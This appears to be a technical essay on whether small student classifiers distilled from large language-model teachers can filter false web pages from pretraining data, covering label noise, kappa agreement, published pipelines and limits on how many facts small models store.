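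A cleaner test keeps the text the same and changes only the stated author. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models (2025)* reports that four models agreed less with a text when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". The largest drop, for DeepSeek Reasoner, was 6% overall and 24% on politics and international relations. The models were rating their agreement, which isn't quite the same as judging truth, but since the text was identical, the attribution must have caused the drop. A developer could run the same check on a teacher by showing it a few hundred pages with and without their web addresses and bylines.

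### Random errors and systematic errors

Two teachers with the same accuracy can produce very different students. Suppose the first teacher gives the wrong label at a fixed rate *e*, regardless of what the page is like. Let *x* stand for everything the student can see of a page. The page can get the label "false" in two ways: it is false and the teacher is right, or it is true and the teacher is wrong. Adding the two probabilities gives

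*P(label = false | x) = (1 − e) P(false | x) + e (1 − P(false | x))*

which simplifies to

*P(label = false | x) = e + (1 − 2e) P(false | x)*

If *e* is below one half, the factor (1 − 2*e*) is positive, so a page that is more likely to be false is also more likely to be labeled "false". A student with enough labels can therefore still learn to rank pages in the right order.

For example, if 5%, 30% and 90% of the pages in three groups are false, a teacher that is wrong 20% of the time will label 23%, 38% and 74% of them false. The groups stay in the same order, but the differences between them shrink to 60% of their true size. Measuring those differences as precisely as with error-free labels takes about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many labels, and more if false pages are rare. The extra labels are affordable at less than a cent each.

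The order also survives if the teacher is simply too critical, provided that it is equally critical of all pages. If it flags a share *a* of true pages and misses a share *b* of false ones, then

*P(label = false | x) = a + (1 − a − b) P(false | x)*

For DeepSeek-R1 on the MedFact texts, *a* is about 75% and *b* about 9%, so the differences shrink to 16% of their true size. A student would need nearly forty times as many labels. The student would also give every page a score above 75%, so the developer couldn't use 50% as the cut-off.

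Now suppose that the teacher's errors depend on style. In this invented example, it trusts sober pages and distrusts sensational ones.

| | Sober page | Sensational page |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the page is false | 30% | 10% |
| Chance that the teacher flags it if it is true | 2% | 20% |
| Chance that the teacher flags it if it is false | 30% | 90% |
| Overall chance of the label "false" | 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 30% = 10.4% | 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 90% = 27% |

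The sober page is three times as likely to be false, but the student will learn to give it less than half the score of the sensational page. More labels won't correct this, because they only bring the student's estimates closer to the teacher's biased rates of 10.4% for the sober page and 27% for the sensational one. The estimates will typically be within 3 to 4 points of those rates with 100 labels for each kind of page, and within half a point with 10,000. Testing the student on held-out labels from the same teacher won't reveal the bias, because those labels share it.

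A real teacher makes both kinds of error. When Lai reran DeepSeek with the same prompt and settings on the 249 genuine gossip articles it had called fake, it changed its verdict on 94 of them. The rate of change across all articles must be lower, because DeepSeek had already got these ones wrong once and many were probably borderline. Asking several times and taking the majority verdict would remove much of this inconsistency, but not the 10-point gap between gossip and hard news.

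### Improving the labels

Using several teachers helps if they make different mistakes. If three teachers are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time, but if they all make the same mistakes, it is still wrong 10% of the time. Lai's results suggest that adding Claude or Gemini to a panel could reduce the bias against gossip. The bias against right-leaning news sites would probably remain after a vote, since all six models in the study by Loru and colleagues shared it.

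The teachers should also vote separately, without discussing the page first. When He and colleagues had copies of DeepSeek-R1 debate each text, the share of correct texts wrongly flagged rose from 75% to 84%. The researchers suggest that an agent visibly contributes to a debate by proposing a new error, but not by agreeing that a text is fine.

Changing the prompt can reduce a known bias in some models. When Lai told DeepSeek that it was an expert fact-checker of entertainment news, 77 of its 155 false alarms were corrected, though some of those verdicts would probably have changed on another run anyway. DeepSeek didn't become worse at detecting fake articles, but it had detected only about half of them before. The same prompt corrected 3 of GPT-5.2's 33 false alarms.

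A developer can also let the teacher answer "can't tell". This removes many guesses but not confident errors. Abstentions tend to cluster on certain topics, such as private life. If the developer drops those pages from the training sample, the student will be trained on little gossip and have little basis for classifying it in the corpus. It is better to keep the pages and make "can't tell" a separate label.

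Human audits are the most direct way to find a systematic bias, provided the auditors don't see the teacher's verdict first and the audit compares different kinds of pages. A developer needs about 160 pages of each kind, all known to be true, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as DeepSeek's (17.5% against 7.4%). If the audit also measures what share of false pages the teacher catches, the developer can correct the student's scores. In the invented example, the correction gives (10.4 − 2) / (30 − 2) = 30% for sober pages and (27 − 20) / (90 − 20) = 10% for sensational pages, which are the true values. But this requires enough confirmed false pages of each kind, and it can't correct a bias that nobody thought to look for.

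The auditors' labels won't be perfect either. Usmanova and colleagues had two Claude models review 40 apparent errors by fact-checking systems, and both models judged 38% of them to be mistakes in the reference labels or matters of interpretation. The models' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.55 (*kappa*), where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Usmanova and colleagues conclude that differences of less than about five points between systems may be due to label errors.

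Search is affordable at this stage because it is run only on the sample. At Google's search price, a sample the size of FineWeb-Edu's would cost about $6,400 with one search per page, or about $258,000 with one search per claim at 40 claims per page. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval (2026)* puts the delay at between a few hundred milliseconds and several seconds per claim, which is manageable if many searches run at once. For recent or disputed claims, the gain in accuracy is probably worth the money. But the teacher's verdict then depends on documents that the student isn't given, so the student may not be able to reproduce it from the page alone.

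## Which judgments survive distillation

A direct test would have a teacher model judge web pages true or false, train a student on those judgments, and check both models against human fact-checkers. A limited search of papers published since June 2025 found no such test. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), which describes a pipeline for cleaning web text, warns that filtering for educational content with a classifier "cannot guarantee truthfulness".

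The closest evidence comes from students trained on many labels at once. *Essential-Web v1.0* trains a student to reproduce a teacher's judgments on twelve labels, from topic to technical correctness. Because the teacher, the student and the pages are the same for every label, comparing how well the student matches the teacher on each one gives some idea of which judgments a small model can learn.

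### Kappa

Two labellers can agree on most pages without reading any of them, as long as both nearly always choose the same common label. Cohen's kappa (κ), which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. If *Pₒ* is the share of pages on which two labellers agree, and *Pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

*κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)*

The numerator is how far the labellers beat chance, and the denominator is how far they could have beaten it.

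In FineWeb-Edu's published counts, for example, the student and its teacher made the same keep-or-discard decision on 94.68% of the test pages. The teacher kept 9.3% of the pages and the student kept 7.5%. If each had picked pages at random at those rates, both would have kept a page 0.7% of the time and both would have discarded it 83.9% of the time, for a chance agreement of 84.63%. So κ is (0.9468 − 0.8463) / (1 − 0.8463), or 0.65. A student that discarded every page would match the teacher on 91% of pages but have a κ of 0.

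A weakness of kappa (κ) is that a few pages can change it a lot when one label is very common. Chance agreement is then close to 1, so the denominator of κ, which is 1 minus chance agreement, is small. Two extra percentage points of raw agreement add 0.04 to κ if chance agreement is 50%, but 0.20 if it is 90%.

### Twelve labels from one teacher

The teacher in *Essential-Web v1.0* is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. The student started as the smallest model in the same family, with half a billion parameters, and Essential AI fine-tuned it on 82 billion tokens of labelled pages. The teacher needed long instructions and wrote answers averaging 791 tokens, while the student needs only the page and writes about 51 tokens, which makes it fifty times faster.

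Before this training, the small model had a κ of 0.00, so its later agreement came from the teacher's labels. After training, it scored far higher than Qwen2.5-14B, a model 28 times its size that followed written instructions and averaged 0.53. More labels would probably not have helped much, since training on 12 billion tokens of pages gave similar results to training on the full 82 billion.

Essential AI compared each model's labels with those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the strongest models of 2024, rather than with facts. Each κ is the average of a model's agreement with the two. The table gives the results for eight of the twelve labels on 2,017 randomly chosen pages.

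| Label | What it records | Teacher's κ | Student's κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic, level 1 | Broad subject, such as science | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Topic, level 3 | Narrow subject, such as algebra | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Document type | Tutorial, news article, product page and so on | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Education level | How much schooling a reader needs | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Reasoning depth | How much reasoning the page contains | 0.67 | 0.87 |
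| Technical correctness | How technically sound the page is | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Missing content | Cut-off text, absent figures and so on | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Extraction artifacts | Leftover code, menus or broken formulas | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| *Average of all twelve* | | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The average fell by only 0.03, but one label fell by 0.47 and two others rose by 0.20. The standard errors are 0.02 or less, so these large changes aren't sampling noise.

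Topic labels survived distillation almost perfectly, and they could also be checked without relying on another model's opinion. Essential AI's staff picked 42 websites on which at least 90% of the pages were about mathematics. The student labelled 97.6% of the pages from these sites as mathematics, but only 0.52% of the whole crawl sample. The teacher's figures on a different sample were 98.0% and 0.50%. The technical correctness label had no such test because no comparable list of technically correct pages exists.

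### Why the student outscored its teacher on technical correctness

Technical correctness is the closest of the twelve labels to truth, and it has the strangest result. It was the teacher's weakest label, yet the student agreed with the reference models much more than the teacher did. The student scored 0.72, higher even than the 0.60 of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The student has only half a billion, so its higher score surely doesn't come from knowing more about technical subjects.

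An appendix to *Essential-Web v1.0* splits κ into raw and chance agreement for four labels. The figures for technical correctness come from a separate set of 871 pages on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), where the student again beat its teacher.

| Label (pages) | Teacher: raw | Teacher: chance | Teacher: κ | Student: raw | Student: chance | Student: κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
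| Technical correctness (STEM) | 77% | 55% | 0.51 | 94% | 78% | 0.75 |
| Reasoning depth (random) | 90% | 69% | 0.67 | 98% | 89% | 0.87 |
| Education level (random) | 96% | 72% | 0.88 | 98% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Extraction artifacts (random) | 93% | 75% | 0.74 | 79% | 71% | 0.27 |

Essential AI's explanation is that κ becomes very sensitive when raw and chance agreement are both high. This accounts for the education-level result, where the student agreed with the reference models slightly more often than the teacher did, and its κ fell only because chance agreement rose from 72% to 91%. But it doesn't account for the result on technical correctness, where raw agreement rose from 77% to 94%.

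The student may have defaulted to the most common grades. The reference labels are the same in both comparisons, so the rise in chance agreement from 55% to 78% must come from the student's answers, which were probably less varied than the teacher's. This can't fully explain the student's results, though, because a student that gave every page the same grade would have a κ of about 0.

The scoring rule may also have contributed to the student's gain. Each model could add a second label when a page seemed to fit two, and Essential AI counted any overlap between two models' labels as full agreement. Suppose a scale has three equally common grades, and a labeller's first guess is right on 60% of pages and its second guess on another 30%. Its κ is 0.40 if it gives only its first guess. If it always gives both, it overlaps with the reference on 90% of pages, against 67% by chance, and its κ rises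 to 0.70 even though its guesses are the same. Essential AI names this leniency as one cause of the high chance agreement, and found that a stricter version that gives partial credit for partial overlap reduced the large swings. If the student gave second labels more often than its teacher, part of its gain came from the scoring.

A more encouraging possibility is that the student averaged out the teacher's random mistakes, as a student with enough labels can. Suppose the reference models label 80% of pages "correct" and the rest "flawed". A teacher that matches them on a random 77% of pages will label 66% of pages "correct" and have a κ of 0.43. If the reference models' labels depend on features available to the student, the student can recover their rule from the teacher's noisy labels. It will then label 80% of pages "correct" and have a κ of 1. Chance agreement will also rise, from 60%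 to 68%, because the student's answers vary less than the teacher's. Less varied answers can therefore result from less noise as well as from less use of the page's content.

Averaging can bring the student closer to the reference models only if all of them respond to something in common. That could be correctness or the appearance of technical competence. The rubric's top grades mention precise definitions and formal proofs, which are easy to recognize without checking whether they are correct. If GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave high grades to pages with these features, a student could match their grades without detecting any errors.

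A little evidence suggests that the student does not grade every page on one general impression. If it did, its labels would be much more closely related to each other than the teacher's are. Essential AI measured this with normalised mutual information, which is 0 for two unrelated labels and 1 for two that duplicate each other. The average over pairs of labels was 0.079 for the teacher and 0.092 for the student, about the same as DeepSeek-V3's 0.093. The student therefore kept its labels fairly separate, but it could still be judging technical correctness by cues specific to that label, such as formulas and defined terms.

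The most likely explanation is that the student learned a more consistent version of the teacher's grading, which depends mostly on how competent a page looks. If agreement with the reference models depended mainly on finding errors, DeepSeek-V3 should have agreed with them more than a student with less than a thousandth of its parameters did. But the published numbers aren't enough to confirm this explanation. A better test would be to insert errors into good pages and see whether the grades fall.

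Even a κ of 0.75 is weak evidence that the student catches the flawed pages a truth filter is supposed to remove. The student's grades differed from the reference models' on about 6% of the STEM pages. If the reference models rated 5% of the pages technically flawed, the student could have given all of those a good grade and still differed on only 6%. A developer would need to know the student's recall on flawed pages.

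### A visible feature that didn't survive

A small student can lose judgments that depend on surface features, not only those that need knowledge. Extraction artifacts such as leftover code, stray menus and garbled formulas are visible in the text, and recognising them takes no knowledge of the subject. Yet on this label the student's disagreements with the reference models tripled, from 7% of pages to 21%. The loss is real, since raw agreement fell along with κ. On STEM pages, κ also fell, from 0.65 to 0.37.

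Choosing the narrow topic label, by contrast, takes some knowledge. The labeller has to choose among up to a thousand subjects, and a model can't recognise a page on algebra unless it has learned which terms belong to algebra. The student chose these labels about as well as its teacher.

How widely the evidence is spread across the page may matter more. Almost every paragraph of an algebra page contains clues to its topic, level and document type, whereas a leftover tag or a broken formula may take up one line of a long page. The missing content label, for which the sign can be a single truncated sentence or a reference to an absent table, also got worse. Two labels are too few to establish a rule, and the student may have struggled with them for some other reason, such as inconsistent training labels. But if the rule is right, truth labels would probably be hard to distill too, because a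 wrong date takes up only a few characters and, unlike a leftover tag, looks normal.

### Equal scores, different pages

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes how Yandex, the Russian search company, looked for web pages that would teach its language model facts. The company's classifiers pick out pages rich in factual knowledge, which are not necessarily true. The comparison is still useful because Yandex trained two students of very different sizes on the same kind of label.

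The developers first checked what their existing filters discarded. They searched the web for pages that helped answer questions from their factual tests, then looked for those pages in the training corpus. Only 35% were there. Filters had removed another 24% from the raw crawl, and the remaining 41% were never in the crawl. The filters had therefore removed about four in ten of the useful pages that reached them. Earlier versions of the pipeline had relied on very light classifiers.

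A large model labelled several hundred thousand pages, and the developers trained two students on these labels, one with 0.5 billion parameters and the other with 8 billion. The two had similar classification scores but ranked the pages quite differently, especially those that the larger student scored above 0.8. Adding these pages to the training corpus produced the most consistent gains on factual tests, which means the smaller student had been rejecting some of the most valuable text.

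Similar scores can hide such a difference because a measure like F1 only counts mistakes. Two students that each miss 200 of 1,000 useful pages and let in 200 useless ones have the same F1, even if one missed near-duplicates of pages already in the corpus and the other missed pages that were the only good source on their subjects. Two truth filters could likewise miss the same number of false pages but differ in how harmful those pages are.

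The developers had the same problem with recall when they used a smaller model for mathematics. The 180-million-parameter classifier was fast and precise, but they dropped it because it discarded too many useful pages.

Running the 8-billion-parameter student over the entire corpus would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* instead describes a cascade in which the large student judges only about 5% of the corpus. The early stages use lenient thresholds because later stages can't recover a page that an early stage rejects. The cascade keeps about 95% of the relevant pages and uses less than a tenth of the compute needed to run the large student throughout. If the full run took 200,000 GPU-hours, the large student would use about 10,000 in the cascade, leaving at most another 10,000 for the lighter stages.

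The recall of a cascade is the product of the recall at each stage:

*R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ*

where *rᵢ* is the share of the relevant pages reaching stage *i* that this stage passes on. Three stages that each keep 95% would keep 86% between them, so the early stages have to do better than the target for the whole cascade.

The early stages of a truth filter would have to recognise suspicious pages and pass them on. If the small model ranks false pages no better than chance and sends 5% of the corpus to the large model, the large model judges only 5% of the false pages and can't catch the rest, however accurate it is. Yandex's cascade works because a light model can tell roughly which pages are full of facts, but that doesn't show whether a light model can tell roughly which pages are false.

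### Larger students

If the smallest students lose some judgments, a developer could use a larger one. *propella-1* compares students of three sizes, all trained on labels from several leading models. Gemini 3 Pro's labels for 3,000 test documents serve as the reference.

| Student's parameters | Agreement with Gemini 3 Pro | Documents per second on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.729 | 39.9 |
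| 1.7 billion | 0.737 | 35.8 |
| 4 billion | 0.779 | 22.4 |

These scores average over 17 of the model's 18 properties, leaving out a one-sentence summary of the page. Eleven of the properties are ordered scales, such as content quality from worst to best. For these the score is a *weighted* kappa,

*κ_w = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ)*

where *Oᵢⱼ* is the share of documents that got grade *i* from one labeller and grade *j* from the other, *Eᵢⱼ* is the share expected by chance, and the weight *wᵢⱼ* is (*i* − *j*)². Confusing the top grade with the bottom one on a five-grade scale therefore counts 16 times as much as being one grade off. The other six properties use different measures of overlap, so the overall figure isn't strictly a kappa.

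Increasing the student's size from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters raised its score by 0.05. Increasing it from 0.6 to 1.7 billion raised the score by only 0.008, hardly more than the 0.006 change from running the 1.7-billion-parameter model at lower numerical precision. The 4-billion-parameter student agreed with Gemini 3 Pro more than Gemini 3 Flash did, even though Flash had the full labelling manual in its prompt and the student had only a short summary.

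The 4-billion-parameter student is nearly seven times the size of the smallest student but takes less than twice as long per document. A developer therefore has little reason to choose the smallest model unless the budget is very tight. In one run, the larger student labelled about 500 million documents in three and a half hours on 3,936 A100 processors.

These results don't measure how much a larger student would improve a truth label, because truth isn't among the properties. Most of the properties, such as length, content type, audience and commercial bias, can be judged from the page itself. A small model already judges most of them well, so a larger one has little room to improve. Judging whether a claim is true depends on how many facts a model has stored, so size could make a much bigger difference there.

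### Agreement with the teacher, with other models and with the facts

The FineWeb-Edu scores measure the student's agreement with its teacher, while the κ values in *Essential-Web v1.0* and the scores in *propella-1* measure its agreement with other models. Neither measures how often the answers are right, and a student can improve on one while getting worse on the other. On the STEM pages, the *Essential-Web* student agreed with the reference models on technical correctness 94% of the time and its teacher did so 77% of the time, so the student must have differed from its teacher on at least 17% of the pages. Many of these differences would be errors if the student were scored against its teacher, but they are improvements when it is scored against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

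Agreement with the teacher can also hide which of the teacher's judgments the student learned. Suppose a teacher flags 1,000 pages as false, 800 for sensational claims in sensational language and 200 for a wrong fact in a sober article. A student that catches 90% of the sensational pages and 5% of the sober ones reproduces 730 of the 1,000 flags. Its recall of 73% is higher than the FineWeb-Edu student's 62%, even though the student has learned almost nothing about wrong facts. A developer can detect this by having the teacher give a reason for each flag and calculating the student's recall for each kind of reason.

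Comparing the student with a different model guards against the teacher's quirks, but not against errors the models share. *propella-1* warns that its students and Gemini 3 Pro may share biases, so high agreement could mask errors that human reviewers would find. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found a bias of this kind when they tested FineWeb-Edu's educational classifier and two from Nvidia. On the original pages, the three gave nearly identical average scores, between 1.17 and 1.19. After the pages were rewritten in the style of Wikipedia, the average rose by 0.30 for FineWeb-Edu's classifier and by 0.41 and 0.43 for Nvidia's. Checking one classifier against another would not have revealed the bias, because they agreed both before and after the rewrite. All three are built on the same embedding model, which may explain the shared bias.

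Essential AI tested whether models were suitable as references. Six people labelled 1,150 pages for topic, document type, reasoning depth and education level. Pairs of people had an average κ between 0.38 and 0.54, while each person agreed more with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 than with any other person. The two models had a κ of 0.81 with each other. This is a good argument for using a model as the reference for a label like document type, where the right answer is largely a matter of convention. It is a weaker argument for truth, because models that learned the same false claim from the web will also agree on it. The people also didn't label technical correctness, so the test doesn't provide even this indirect support for the label that matters most here.

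To connect a student to the truth, a developer needs to know how the teacher does on pages that really are false. If the teacher catches a share *t* of them, and the student flags a share *a* of those the teacher caught and a share *m* of those it missed, then the student's recall on false pages is

*R = t × a + (1 − t) × m*

If a teacher catches 70% of false pages, and a student flags 60% of those and 10% of the false pages the teacher misses, the student catches 45% of all false pages. Agreement between the models isn't enough to calculate the 70%, 60% or 10%, because each requires knowing which pages are false. One set of pages can provide all three figures if human fact-checkers judge it without seeing either model's verdict and it contains enough false pages written in a sober style.

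## The argument that a small classifier cannot recognise falsity

No published experiment settles whether a student can learn to judge truth, but there is a general argument that it can't, at least for most false claims:

1. The student has only the text of the page.
2. A false statement can have exactly the same style as a true one.
3. To tell the two apart, the student must have stored the fact.
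4. A small model stores few facts.
5. The teacher's labels cover few of the facts in the corpus, so training on them doesn't fill the gap.
6. Training therefore teaches the student whatever else goes with the label "false", such as a sensational tone.

"The capital of Greece is Athens" and "The capital of Greece is Thessaloniki" form a *minimal pair*, two texts that differ only in the fact that makes one true and the other false. Both sentences are short, calm and grammatical. Someone who had never heard of Greece would have to guess which was true, and a student that hadn't stored the fact could do no better.

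### The best a student can do without the fact

Let *S* stand for the features of a page that the student can use, such as its tone, topic and vocabulary. Pages with the same *S* get the same score, and the best score for them is the share that are false, *P(false | S)*. If the student has to choose between "true" and "false", its most accurate choice is the more common label. Its accuracy over all pages is therefore at most the average of

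*max( P(false | S), 1 − P(false | S) )*

In a minimal pair, *S* is the same for both texts and one of them is false, so *P(false | S)* is one half. Any verdict based on *S* is right for one text and wrong for the other, so accuracy is exactly chance. More labels or a different threshold can't help, because neither changes *S*.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a case of this limit for trigram models, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. In the paper's example, the model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of..." and the same sentence beginning with "He". The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind", but the model uses only the words "out of" in both cases, so it must be wrong at least half the time.

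An ordinary test set can hide this limit because the true version of a fact is usually more common on the web. A student that labels every page true would score well on such a test set, but only 50% on one made of minimal pairs.

However, the limit depends on *S* rather than on the text itself. The two sentences about Greece differ by one word. A student that has stored Athens as the capital can use whether a sentence matches that fact as an extra feature, which separates the pair. So the argument depends on how many facts a student can store.

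### How many facts fit in a small model

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge language models can store. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people and chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and gender at random, so a model could only get these details right by storing them. They then trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on these biographies alone. Each person's details contain 47.6 bits of information, and the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, however deep or wide they were.

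By this measure, a student with 109 million parameters, about the size of FineWeb-Edu's, could store at most

*109 million × 2 bits = 218 million bits*

or 27 megabytes. That is enough for the details of 4.6 million people, or about 27 million single facts of 8 bits each.

The models stored 2 bits per parameter only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, they stored 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, the capacity for facts that appeared 100 times fell by a further factor of 20. Real web text is closer to that mixture than to a corpus of pure biographies.

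Other measurements give different limits. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used random data to estimate that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small models on facts from Wikidata, a public database of about 15 billion facts. By extrapolation, they estimate that storing all of Wikidata would take a trillion parameters, or about 67 per fact, and 100 passes over the data.

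| Assumption | Facts that fit in 109 million parameters | Compared with Wikidata |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 bits per parameter | 49 million | 0.3% |
| 2 bits (each fact seen 1,000 times) | 27 million | 0.2% |
| 1 bit (each fact seen 100 times) | 14 million | 0.1% |
| 67 parameters per fact | 1.6 million | 0.01% |
| 0.05 bits (seen 100 times, mostly junk text) | 0.7 million | 0.005% |

A filter has an easier task than these models did, because it only has to recognise a fact, not produce it. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, work out the minimum memory for this task when the true facts are a small, random subset of all plausible claims. If a model wrongly rejects a share *m* of the true facts and wrongly accepts a share *f* of the false claims, it needs at least

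*(1 − m) log₂( (1 − m) / f ) + m log₂( m / (1 − f) )*

bits per fact. With both error rates at 5%, that is 3.8 bits, so 218 million bits would cover 57 million facts, about twice as many as before. But a student that rejects 5% of true claims would still flag most long pages that contain no errors. With both error rates at 1%, the cost rises to 6.5 bits, and accepting no false claims at all would take unlimited memory. Changing the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other.

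Even 27 million facts might be enough for many pages, since web pages mention well-known facts far more often than obscure ones. But real models of this size seem to store much less. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) tested models on sets of sentences that differ only in the answer, such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" and the same sentence with Thimphu or Buenos Aires. It favoured subjects with Wikipedia pages in several languages, so most of the facts should be fairly well known. BERT, an older language model with 109 million parameters, ranked the true sentence first in only 18.4% of cases. A version about three times as large reached 19.9%. Choosing between two sentences would be easier, but a model that had stored tens of millions of the best-known facts would surely have done better.

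### What the labels can add

A student could in principle learn new facts from the teacher's labels, but the classifier that Penedo and colleagues trained could not, because they froze the embedding model and trained only one layer, which has 769 parameters.

A developer can train the whole student instead. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) describes a filter that sorts lines of web text into nine classes, which did better in preliminary tests when training also updated the underlying model. Fine-tuning can store facts, though not always efficiently. Guo and Li used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters, to teach a 2-billion-parameter model 10,000 book or ID numbers. The model stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trained parameter.

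The student would also have to learn the facts from the labelled pages. If each page has 1,000 tokens, FineWeb has about 15 billion pages, so a sample of 460,000 covers one in 33,000. With 40 claims per page, the sample contains about 18 million claims, many of them repeats. If each page has a single label, the student isn't told which claims were wrong.

A developer can estimate how much of the corpus such a sample covers. Kalai and colleagues use a method, dating back to Alan Turing, that takes the share of observations appearing exactly once in a sample as a rough estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If 60% of the claims in the labelled sample appear only once, about 60% of the claims on other pages will be missing from the sample. For those claims, the student has to rely on what it stored before distillation.

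### Falsehoods that the text gives away

Recognising some false claims requires no stored facts. If a page says that a man was born in 1820 and died in 1875 aged 60, at least one of the three numbers must be wrong. A student model could detect this even if its training data never mentioned him.

Kalai and colleagues study "Is-It-Valid" classification, in which a model has to tell valid statements from errors, given equal numbers of each. Misspelled greetings are easy to spot because spelling follows patterns. The error in "There are 3 L's in SPELL" can also be found from the text alone, but the classifier has to count the letters. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so a classifier that hasn't stored it can only guess whether a stated date is correct.

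Counting can be difficult even for a large model. DeepSeek-V3, which has about 600 billion parameters, answered 2 or 3 each of the ten times it was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. An embedding model processes the page in a single pass, so it can't write out intermediate steps like these. A small student may therefore miss an error even when the text contains all the evidence of it.

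Other facts are partly predictable. Lu and colleagues found that models could guess some types of fact about companies that weren't in the training data. A company's legal form, for example, is often part of its name. A student could flag a claim that breaks such a pattern, but it would also flag the true exceptions.

For facts without a pattern, a language model's ability to classify statements is closely tied to what it generates. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained only to predict text has a generation error rate at least about twice its error rate on the Is-It-Valid task, apart from some small corrections. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, it should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The facts that appear once are used to estimate how many never appear, but the model is unlikely to store even those seen once well. In experiments by Lu and colleagues,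 models stored almost nothing accurately with fewer than about 35 passes over the data, and later facts overwrote earlier ones.

### Common and rare falsehoods

Popular myths are an exception to the claim that the labels cover too little. If a myth appears on one page in 10,000, a sample of 460,000 pages will contain about 46 copies, often in nearly the same words, and the student can memorise it. A falsehood that appears on one page in 10 million has only a 4.5% chance of being in the sample, although the corpus has about 1,500 copies.

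The student needs these labels because its earlier training may have taught it the myth. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes models trained on mathematical problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59% of the probability to the correct answers, where 50% would mean no preference. When the errors followed a rule the model could learn, the correct share in larger models fell from 5 points above the no-preference level to 7 points below it. A popular myth is more like the second case, because thousands of pages repeat the same false claim.

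Learning myths as a list has a cost, however, because a student that only matches the wording will also flag pages that debunk them.

A rare false claim can still be easy to detect if the truth is common. Few pages say that the capital of Greece is Thessaloniki, but a student model that has stored the right answer doesn't need to have seen the wrong one. Greece is therefore a poor example for the argument, since even a small model may have stored its capital. The founding year of a village school is a better example, because neither the right year nor a wrong one is likely to appear often enough for a student to learn it.

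### Traits that truthful authors share

Even if the student can't check a claim, it might recognise the kind of author who is usually right. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that truthful authors share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, and that language models learn to group such authors into a "truthful persona".

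Researchers fine-tuned the language model Alpaca on truthful answers to questions about common misconceptions, then tested it on unrelated questions. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%, while training on ordinary trivia didn't raise it. The facts in the training questions can't have supplied the answers to the test questions, so the model must have learned something more general. Part of what it learned may have been superficial, since "no" is often the right answer to such questions.

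In a second experiment, invented authors wrote arithmetic equations, and each author used either the right or the wrong meaning for each operator. When some authors were truthful about nearly all operators, a small model correctly predicted that a similar author would be truthful about a new operator. When each author was truthful about a different set of operators, the model had no reliable way to generalise. The persona therefore helps only if authors who are right about one subject tend to be right about others.

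Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, looked for this tendency in 2,913 news articles. About 2.1% of the events mentioned were labelled "certainly false", and pairs of such events appeared in the same article twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. "The talks did not take place" would count as false even if the article was right, so the result may only show that denials cluster.

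Their experiment with Llama 3 8B is more convincing. The model was 4.6 times less likely to complete a factual statement correctly after two false sentences than after two true ones. It had apparently learned from real text that false statements tend to appear together.

If errors do cluster, a student could judge a page from the few facts it has stored. Suppose again that nine pages in ten are 99% accurate and the tenth is 59% accurate. If the student can check only 5 of the 40 claims on each page, and flags the page when at least two of those 5 are wrong, it will catch 68% of the bad pages and flag 0.1% of the good ones. This works only if bad pages get well-known facts wrong as often as obscure ones. The student would miss a page that is right about famous events but wrong about local ones.

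A classifier could also identify careless authors by their style, but it would then be using style as a proxy for truth, and it would score a false page in formal prose too high because similar pages are accurate. Joshi and colleagues say they can't tell whether the features behind the persona are spurious. Either way, the persona describes the author, so it can't separate a true passage from a false one that differs only in an obscure date.

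### Larger students

A student with 8 billion parameters could store 16 billion bits of knowledge at 2 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits. In theory, a student of that size could store most well-documented facts, but in practice many of them will appear too rarely in its training data for it to store them.

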